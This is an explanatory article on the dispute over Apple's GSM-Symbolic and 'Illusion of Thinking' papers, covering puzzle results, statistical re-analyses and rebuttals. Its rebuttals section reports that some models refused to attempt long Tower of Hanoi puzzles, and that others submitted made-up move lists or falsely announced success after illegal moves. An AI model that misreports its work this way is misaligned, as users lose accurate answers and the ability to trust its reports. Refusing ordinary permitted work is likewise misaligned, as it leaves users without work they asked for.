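# Do reasoning models truly reason? Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over it

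## Reasoning models and Apple's first test, GSM-Symbolic (2024)

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long text before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and other AI companies soon followed. These models do far better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether the improvement reflects true reasoning. Two papers from Apple set off much of the argument. The first, "GSM-Symbolic" (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), argued that language models solve school mathematics largely by matching problems to similar ones from their training. The second, "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), used puzzles to raise the same doubt about reasoning models in particular.

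### From prompts to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run involves a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that has to answer immediately must solve the whole problem with very little computation. If it writes out intermediate results first, it can use them in every later run.

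Researchers began to use this in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked solutions before the question, or asked the model to "think step by step", and answers to simple logic and mathematics problems improved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) gave 5,000 school word problems to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It got 24.1% right when asked to answer immediately and 95.0% when asked for steps.

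OpenAI trained o1 to produce such text unprompted. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the kinds of text that led to correct answers. Companies call this text a "chain of thought" or "thinking". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects that anyone who uses these names assumes, without showing it, that the model is thinking. He calls the text "intermediate tokens" instead.

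"Reasoning" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a system reasons if it correctly answers problems that are new to it. In the stronger sense, it must also use a valid general procedure that would work just as well on any other problem of the same kind. A pupil who has noticed that "altogether" nearly always means "add" may meet the weaker standard for a long time without meeting the stronger one. The best models now do very well by the weaker standard. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, Quanta Magazine reported. The stronger standard still matters because a method that relies on resemblance to familiar problems can fail without warning when a new problem looks similar but needs a different solution.

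Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". They stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions and imitated steps. But their experiments score only final answers, so their case depends on whether the process can be inferred from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Names, numbers and extra clauses

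GSM-Symbolic is based on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the strongest models got about 95% of its test questions right. But public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect recall. This problem, called data contamination, is hard for outsiders to rule out because companies seldom disclose what they train on.

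The Apple researchers turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They specified the permitted values for each variable and added conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They then generated 50 variants of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions, and arranged them in 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set. They tested 21 open models with at most 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview). Every prompt included eight worked examples.

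Scores varied from set to set, although every set required the same steps. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Most models also scored lower on the variants than on the original 100 questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a hint of contamination. In their table, o1-mini rises from 93.0% to 94.5% and GPT-4o falls by 0.1 points, so they overstate the result when they write that the performance of all models drops. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score. Changing the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it further.

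They next varied the length of the problems. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause cuts the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24, and a second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers it to $18. With two such clauses added, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview's did not fall.

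The last variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that contains a number but doesn't affect the answer ("no-op" is programmers' slang for an instruction that does nothing). In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185, as did Meta's Llama3-8B. In another problem, o1-preview had to total a bill at current prices. The question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and the model deducted the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

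| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, full test | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 85.3 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini lost the most, 65.7 points, or nearly four fifths of its original score. The two reasoning models lost much less, 29.1 points for o1-mini and 17.5 for o1-preview. Even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, the scores of the main models tested this way did not recover, though some weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models convert statements into operations without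 understanding them, for example by treating "discount" as multiplication. They also concluded that the models' reasoning is mostly pattern matching, which means producing an answer by its similarity to training examples rather than by a rule that holds for new cases.

### What chance and larger numbers explain

Chance alone would produce the gaps of 12 and 15 points that the paper stresses. Suppose a model has, for whatever reason, an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The number it gets right in a set of 100 then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. The spread is smaller if the model finds some templates easier than others but has the same average.

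Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this kind of argument against the paper. They found that the spread Apple observed was narrower than the simple model predicts. The rise in variance on longer problems follows from the same formula, since p(1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half. The Apple team had read that rise as pattern matching becoming harder. When each model was tested separately for a drop, only three of the 25 (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral) did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, and one did significantly better. Pooling the models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

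In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results on the drop are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. In their view, a true reasoner solves a problem under every choice of names or under none, rather than with a probability such as 80%, so any variation counts against it. They showed that Gemma2-9B does not meet this standard even when only the names change. Their position is coherent but very demanding. They acknowledge in a footnote that humans make slips too, and if any slip disproves reasoning, the test cannot distinguish an unreliable reasoner from a pattern matcher.

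Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template in the GSM-Symbolic paper's first figure could not regenerate the original question, which has 62 toys, because the template draws numbers from 100 to 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic errors, which are different from errors in choosing what to calculate. They estimated that the wider ranges in this template lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, compared with an overall drop of 5.9, and Llama3-8B's by less than one point.

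Apple's answer is in an appendix. The variants do have more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but the researchers checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the variants and 97.1% on problems with two extra clauses. On a problem with four calculations, the extra errors would lower accuracy by about two points, which is a fair part of Gemma's eight-point loss on the variants. Arithmetic errors do not explain Gemma's 58% failure rate on problems with two added clauses, because even six calculations per problem would produce a failure rate of around 16%.

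The most careful re-analysis so far is *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), which re-ran 20 of the open models. Its statistical model accounts for each variant sharing a template with its original, which makes real differences easier to detect. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests. The numbers in the question texts are larger than in GSM8K. Apple had said they were not, but it had counted digits in the answers. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's deficit disappeared when it could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training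 data. So the claim that language models in general break down when the numbers change does not hold up, although a few small models of 2024 probably did rely on familiar wording.

### The irrelevant clause

When Ivanova and colleagues ran the same tests on the NoOp scores, however, they found a significant drop for all 25 models, which they called the most interesting result in the paper. A drop from 95% to 66% is too large to be explained by chance or by large numbers in the problems.

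It is harder to establish what the NoOp result reveals about the models, partly because Apple never released the questions and other researchers have had to write their own. Qu and Gomes wrote a set and added two control clauses of the same length as the distracting one. On Llama-3.3-70B, with steps written out, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.1% with a harmless clause that had no digits, to 89.8% with a harmless clause that had the same digits as the distracting one, and to 78.0% with the distracting clause itself. Extra length therefore had almost no effect, the digits lowered accuracy somewhat, and most of the drop came from adding a clause that seems to call for an operation.

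Qu and Gomes also looked for where the error arises inside Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. They paired a problem the model solved, containing the harmless clause, with one it failed, containing the distracting clause, and copied the internal state for the question's tokens from the first run into the second. Copying at any layer up to the 22nd fully carried over the successful run's outcome, but by the 36th layer it had almost no effect. Their other experiments link this range of layers to choosing the operations, and a later range, around layer 40, to filling in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the earlier range corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads elsewhere.

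From this they argue that the failure is a local fault in a staged procedure rather than a general breakdown of reasoning. That is good evidence against the strongest reading of NoOp, that the models' answers rest only on resemblance. But their findings fit a weaker reading rather well. The models still subtract because a clause sounds like a subtraction, which is the behaviour the Apple team described, and identifying the layers responsible does not make that a valid reason to subtract.

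Another objection is that the models were making a sensible guess about what the questioner meant, since people rarely mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last of which was a frontier model at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 distracting clauses, and the full set reproduced drops close to Apple's. GPT-5.5 then classified 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, the drops shrank to between zero and two points, none of them distinguishable from zero, even for GPT-4o, which had lost over 30 points in Apple's test.

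If that holds, ambiguity caused much of the NoOp effect, but there are reasons for caution. With 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. A second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses where GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so "truly irrelevant" is far from a clear category (though the result was the same under either audit). The filter also removed some clauses that a careful reader would ignore. One was a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which closely resembles the inflation problem that o1-preview got wrong. Removing whatever a language model finds confusing is bound to make the test easier for language models. The kiwi problem is a good case for judging the ambiguity objection. Its extra clause is odd and may well prompt a subtraction, but no reading of "how many kiwis does Oliver have" excludes the small ones.

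In related tests on the models of 2025, rewording alone was a minor problem, but irrelevant material still hurt some systems. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on the original mathematics problems and 96.4% on reworded ones, and most other models lost a few points at most. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two irrelevant facts to school problems in Bangla, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20%. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) ran a harsher test, adding passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 83.2%, a difference of one or two problems on a 30-problem exam. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 76.0% to 41.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than DeepSeek-R1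 did, 14.6 points compared with about five.

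## Apple's puzzle experiments in "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025)

Scores on GSM-Symbolic could not show why a model had failed. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The six researchers, four of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, gave the reasoning models of early 2025 puzzles whose size they could set, instead of school mathematics.

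### Why puzzles

"The Illusion of Thinking" first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on mathematics. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without intermediate tokens. The other was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model on which R1 is built. Both members of a pair got the same total number of tokens. An ordinary model writes less per attempt, so it could make more attempts, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 30% of the time reaches 83% with five attempts.

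On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning models and ordinary models did about equally well. The reasoning models were slightly ahead on the 2024 AIME competition and further ahead on the 2025 one. The gap may have widened because the newer exam was harder and reasoning helped more, or because the older problems had leaked into the training data and helped the ordinary models keep up. Human competitors did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the 2025 exam was easier, yet the models did worse on it. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of possible contamination and decided against using mathematics tests for their study.

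A researcher can make a puzzle harder by adding a disk or block without changing the rules. The prompt can state every rule, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and a program can check every move. The researchers also say that puzzles avoid contamination, but this is only partly true. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and explanations of how to solve it are all over the web, though a written-out list of the 1,023 moves for ten disks is much rarer.

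### The four puzzles and the scoring

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is recursive: move the upper N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the work and adds one move, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. The models had to list every move as a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. For three disks, a correct answer is:

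`moves = [ [1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1], [3, 0, 2], [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2] ]`

Checker Jumping starts with N red checkers on the left of a row, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour into it, but it may never move back, so a wrong move can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Each of the 2N checkers must advance N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Each of the N^2 red-blue pairs must pass each other by a jump, which covers two squares, so 2N squares remain for slides. The solution therefore takes N^2 jumps and 2N slides, or (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

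In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more. Critics soon pointed out that the three-person limit makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. Three pairs need 11 crossings. In Blocks World, the solver rebuilds stacks of blocks into a given arrangement by moving one top block at a time, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

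The main comparison again used the Claude and DeepSeek pairs, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. OpenAI hides o3-mini's intermediate tokens, so that model appeared only in experiments that did not require reading them. No model could run a program. A simulator played through each list of moves and rejected the whole solution if any move was illegal or the final position was wrong. For the Tower of Hanoi, it accepted solutions longer than the shortest one.

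This rule is harsh on long solutions. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 31-move solution in 73% of attempts but a 255-move solution in only 8%. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model always fails. If it fails all 25 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

### What the models did

The results fall into three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The middle range counts in favour of reasoning models. The ordinary models could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and still did not catch up, so the amount of text alone does not explain the advantage.

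Accuracy collapsed in all five reasoning models that the researchers tested on larger puzzles: o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size at which accuracy collapsed depended on the model and, even more, on the type of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models typically failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
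| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | About 4 checkers a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | Varied; DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% with 4 blocks and almost none with 30 |

In some cases, the collapse in accuracy was spread over several puzzle sizes. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, but about 0% with nine.

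The number of intermediate tokens at first rose with puzzle size, as expected, but began to fall near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The fall was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues infer a "fundamental scaling limitation" in how these models think. The counts are sound, but they don't show why a model stopped early. The same curve would appear if the model had lost track of the problem or if it had learned to avoid writing out very long lists.

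The researchers then added the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode (a program outline in near-plain English), so that the models only had to carry it out. They expected this to help a lot, since finding a method should take more computation than following one. Accuracy hardly changed, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. So the difficulty was in carrying out the steps. This fits an excerpt in the paper from a two-disk puzzle, in which Claude wrote out the recursive method itself, apparently from memory.

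A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with Checker Jumping and gets the same result, but this second test is weaker than the researchers suggest. Their pseudocode describes a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move and backs up when stuck. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, so the prompt included much less of the solution than the Tower of Hanoi prompt did.

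Success also depended little on the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and typically made its first error around the fourth crossing. The researchers suspect that the models rarely saw larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web has few examples, but they did not examine any training data. They reject the explanation that River Crossing has more possibilities to search through, and at these sizes they are right. Six people and a boat can be arranged across two banks in at most 2^7 = 128 ways, while eight disks can be arranged on three pegs in 3^8 = 6,561. But someone who knows the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search at all, whereas River Crossing has no equally simple method. The contrast may therefore reflect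 the difference between following a known procedure and finding a solution, as well as how familiar the puzzles were.

The last result is that Claude sometimes made its first error earlier when the puzzle had more disks. With ten disks, it wrote more than 100 correct moves before going wrong, but with twelve it sometimes went wrong before the 50th. This is odd because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are exactly the shortest ten-disk solution. To move twelve disks to the last peg, the recursive method first moves eleven to the middle peg, and to do that it first moves ten to the last peg. So Claude was making errors in a sequence of moves that it could get right when asked about fewer disks.

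A system that ran the procedure with occasional random slips should do equally well on that stretch in both puzzles, so a reliable difference would be strong evidence that something else was going on. It is less clear that the difference is reliable. If slips happen at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the first slip's position is about equal to its mean, so one run failing at move 50 and another reaching move 100 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Shojaee and colleagues say only that the reversal happens at times.

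### Candidate solutions inside the intermediate tokens

The prompts required the models to write a full list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution, so the researchers could check these intermediate solutions as well as the final answer. They extracted every list from Claude's intermediate tokens, ran each through the simulator, and recorded its position in the text, whether it was correct, and where its first error was.

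With one to four disks, Claude usually produced a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones, which researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, correct solutions tended to come after incorrect ones. With eight or more, hardly any solution in the text was correct, and Claude often stayed with an early wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have some ability to correct themselves, but that it is inefficient and fails as the puzzles grow.

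The researchers kept only the first copy of any list that appeared more than once, which weakens the overthinking result. If a model finds the right answer at once and then checks it five times, those five repetitions are dropped from the data, while the first copy of any wrong list stays. On a small puzzle with few sensible solutions, this filter alone would make accuracy appear to decline as the text goes on. In the two-disk excerpt, Claude gave the correct three moves near the start and then repeated them six times, and the filter would remove all six repetitions. Some of this repetition is understandable, because the description of the goal, as Claude copied it out, seemed to be missing a piece. It mentioned only disk 1 on the last peg, and Claude returned to this more than once.

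Another excerpt is stronger evidence against the model. In a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs, Claude rejected legal moves as violations. It then accepted a solution in which the third crossing leaves an actor on the far bank with the wrong agent, and declared that nobody had broken the rule. With only five crossings, the puzzle's length cannot explain the failure. The standard prompt also includes a correct solution for two pairs, as an example of the required format. Claude plainly misapplied a stated rule here, though one excerpt cannot establish how common such failures were.

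### From collapse to "fundamental barriers"

The researchers conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". By generalizable reasoning they mean something close to the stronger sense of the word, a procedure that keeps working on new and larger cases. They do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. In all four puzzles, the accuracy of every reasoning model tested fell to about zero beyond some size. (Measured.)
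2. A larger puzzle has the same rules as a smaller one and needs more steps of the same kind. (True by design for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping; less clear for River Crossing, where the boat changes size.)
3. A system that had learned the general procedure would therefore go on solving larger puzzles as long as it had room to write. (Assumed.)
4. The models had room, because they stopped well short of their token budgets and wrote less as the puzzles became harder. (The token counts are measured. That the unused tokens would have been enough is inferred, and critics disputed it for the largest Hanoi puzzles.)
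5. The models did not fail for want of a method, because giving them one did not help. (The lack of improvement is measured; the explanation is inferred.)
6. So the models have not learned general procedures, and their success depends on how closely a puzzle resembles their training data. (Inferred.)
7. The limit comes from the current way of building reasoning models, and is not peculiar to the models tested. (Inferred from the similar curves of a few models.)

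The argument depends most on premise 3, which the experiments do not test. This premise resembles the all-or-none standard that the GSM-Symbolic team had defended. A system can have a correct procedure and still execute it unreliably, and with all-or-nothing scoring even a small error rate makes accuracy collapse. The paper's best evidence of something worse than unreliability comes from the early errors with twelve disks and the broken rule with two pairs, neither of which depends on a very long answer.

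Premise 7 goes furthest beyond the data. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. A failure shared by one generation of models may come from their shared training methods, which can change within months. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Kambhampati thinks that newer models have the same limit but reach it on harder problems, though the improvement is uneven.

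The conclusion is more cautious than the title. Shojaee and colleagues write "may be encountering", and in the abstract they describe "raising crucial questions" about true reasoning, without declaring that the models have none. They acknowledge that puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent problems that are less tidy or need more knowledge. Their simulators can check every step, which is seldom possible outside such puzzles. They also used most of the models through company interfaces and could not inspect the internal computation. This last limitation matters for premise 6, because a claim about what procedure a model has learned is a claim about its internal workings, and the researchers had only the model's text as evidence.

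## Rebuttals, Gary Marcus's defence and Apple's reply (June 2025 to 2026)

The most widely shared rebuttal of "The Illusion of Thinking" began as a joke. Alex Lawsen produced *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which wrote most of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and found its success "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen recalling that a researcher said conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But one of its objections was plainly right, and a second version corrected its worst mistake. Apple later answered its critics in an appendix to a revised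 version of its paper.

### Token limits and unfinished lists

One popular objection was that the models reached their output limit. Simon Willison, a software developer who had skimmed the paper, described the puzzles as growing until the models "run out of output tokens". Lawsen's first version supported this with a calculation, which assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far after every move. That takes about 81,000 tokens for seven disks. The limit was 64,000, so the models would have had to fail just where Apple saw accuracy begin to collapse.

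Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, but go straight to the final list, at about 10 tokens a move. On that basis, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so thirteen is impossible. Twelve is also impossible if the model writes the full list in both its intermediate tokens and its answer. But eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen concedes in the second version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and Marcus makes the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They add that with ten disks, models typically make their first wrong move within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 required moves, long before the tokens run out.

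Lawsen then fell back on a different explanation, that models stop early because they predict the answer will be too long. A user on X had found a model writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, found something similar when he reran the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Chan considers this behaviour "evidence of good judgment".

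Chan's observation explains the falling token counts better than a "fundamental scaling limitation" does, and Apple's appendix does not address it. But the explanation has two weaknesses. First, he saw the behaviour from nine disks up, while the models were already failing at seven or eight. Second, a model shows good judgment when it treats a task as too long, but not when it then submits a made-up list as its answer. Apple discarded responses that ignored the required format, so flat refusals probably did not count as failures, but made-up lists did.

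Some failures involve no decision to stop. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves, without intermediate tokens. It made 22 correct moves, put disk 5 on top of disk 3, continued with illegal moves for another 40 steps, and at step 63 output that all the disks had arrived.

### Puzzles with no solution

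The objection to River Crossing was correct. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a two-seat boat, up to five with three seats, and any number with four or more. Apple had set three-seat puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen wrote that models lost marks for recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gave no example of a model doing so.

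Apple's reply is evasive about the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, making those cases less suitable for testing planning, so they limit the analysis to five pairs or fewer. They never say outright that the cases they dropped had no solution. Their main point still holds, though, because the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

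"The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that models failed at larger River Crossing puzzles because such puzzles are rare on the web. Chan doubted this, since solutions for three pairs and a two-seat boat are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, though usually under the names "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". He also noticed informally that models seemed to do much better when the puzzle used one of those names instead of "actors and agents". He published no scores for this, and offered it as the best case for Apple's side. If it holds up, it is fairly good evidence that success depended on recognising a familiar problem.

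In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but this is less impressive than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their own agent, and the 197 crossings repeat the same two steps.

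Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work and there is no such routine. So failures remained after the impossible puzzles were removed, but they no longer increased with puzzle size.

### Whether small errors add up

The collapse might also come from occasional mistakes alone. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of completing n moves without error is p^n.

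| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% |

Lawsen gives this formula but rejects it as a description of the models, because it assumes they cannot notice their limitations and adapt. Others took the formula more seriously, and two of Apple's replies are relevant to it.

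One argument is that the first error comes early, around move 40 or 50 even with eight disks. This is a good answer to the claim about token limits, but it doesn't rebut the claim that errors compound. With a constant 1% chance of error on each move, the first error comes at move 100 on average, however many moves remain.

The other reply concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable one. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way, and it did slightly worse. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World.

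This is fair evidence that unlucky picks of improbable tokens are not the main problem. But a model can give its highest probability to a wrong move, and at temperature zero it will then make that move every time. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so the result for each puzzle size is closer to a single trial than to 25.

Apple's main results are stronger evidence against the simple theory of slips than either reply is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time and the eight-disk version almost never. If the error rate per move were constant, a model that succeeds 95% of the time over 31 moves would succeed 66% of the time over 255. No constant rate fits both results, so Claude must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. River Crossing is even harder to explain this way. To succeed only 5% of the time over 11 crossings,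 a model would have to get about a quarter of its crossings wrong, which is too many to call slips.

Lawsen also objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move follows from a simple rule, while finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is a hard search problem. Apple's original prompt for Blocks World asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any correct solution. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have attempted a harder task than the one Apple scored. Apple removed the word "minimum" from the prompt in the revised paper and did not mention the change in its replies to critics.

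### Programs and tools

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out every move would take roughly 328,000. He gives no scores and says the budget did not allow enough trials for a proper statistical test. The claim is easy to believe because the program is only a few lines long, and the dispute is about what it proves.

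Shojaee and colleagues reply that the training data probably contains ready-made code for the solution, so allowing tools would not show whether a model can understand a problem and carry out logical steps. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it, an analogy Marcus also uses. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In their view, a model could likewise use tools effectively without understanding the problem.

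That comparison weakens Apple's own test at least as much. The man in the room follows a long list of instructions perfectly, which is what Apple asked its models to do when it put the algorithm in the prompt. If following rules perfectly doesn't show understanding, it is hard to see why a mistake in following them should show a lack of it. Apple has a stronger argument that writing a program becomes informative where no known program exists. A new puzzle with unfamiliar rules would test that, unlike the Tower of Hanoi.

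Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone. Chatbots already come with a code interpreter, which runs the programs they write, and a person faced with 1,023 moves would also write a script. Marcus agrees that code helps, and he calls its success a "huge vindication" of his long-standing argument for combining neural networks with symbolic methods such as explicit programs and logic.

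Both sides are right about different things. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system should test it with its tools, but Apple's claim was about what the model does unaided, and the results of a program run elsewhere cannot refute that. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

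### Marcus and Chan on generalisation

Marcus defended Apple's conclusion most forcefully. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he connects it to his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise to cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down outside it. His early papers reported such failures in the networks of the time on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. In 1999 he reported that seven-month-old infants could extend a pattern in a way those networks could not. He considers the puzzle results the same failure in newer models. He finds it "ominous" that models do well enough at six disks to look as if they have mastered the puzzle, but collapse by eight. A user cannot know beforehand which size will be too large.

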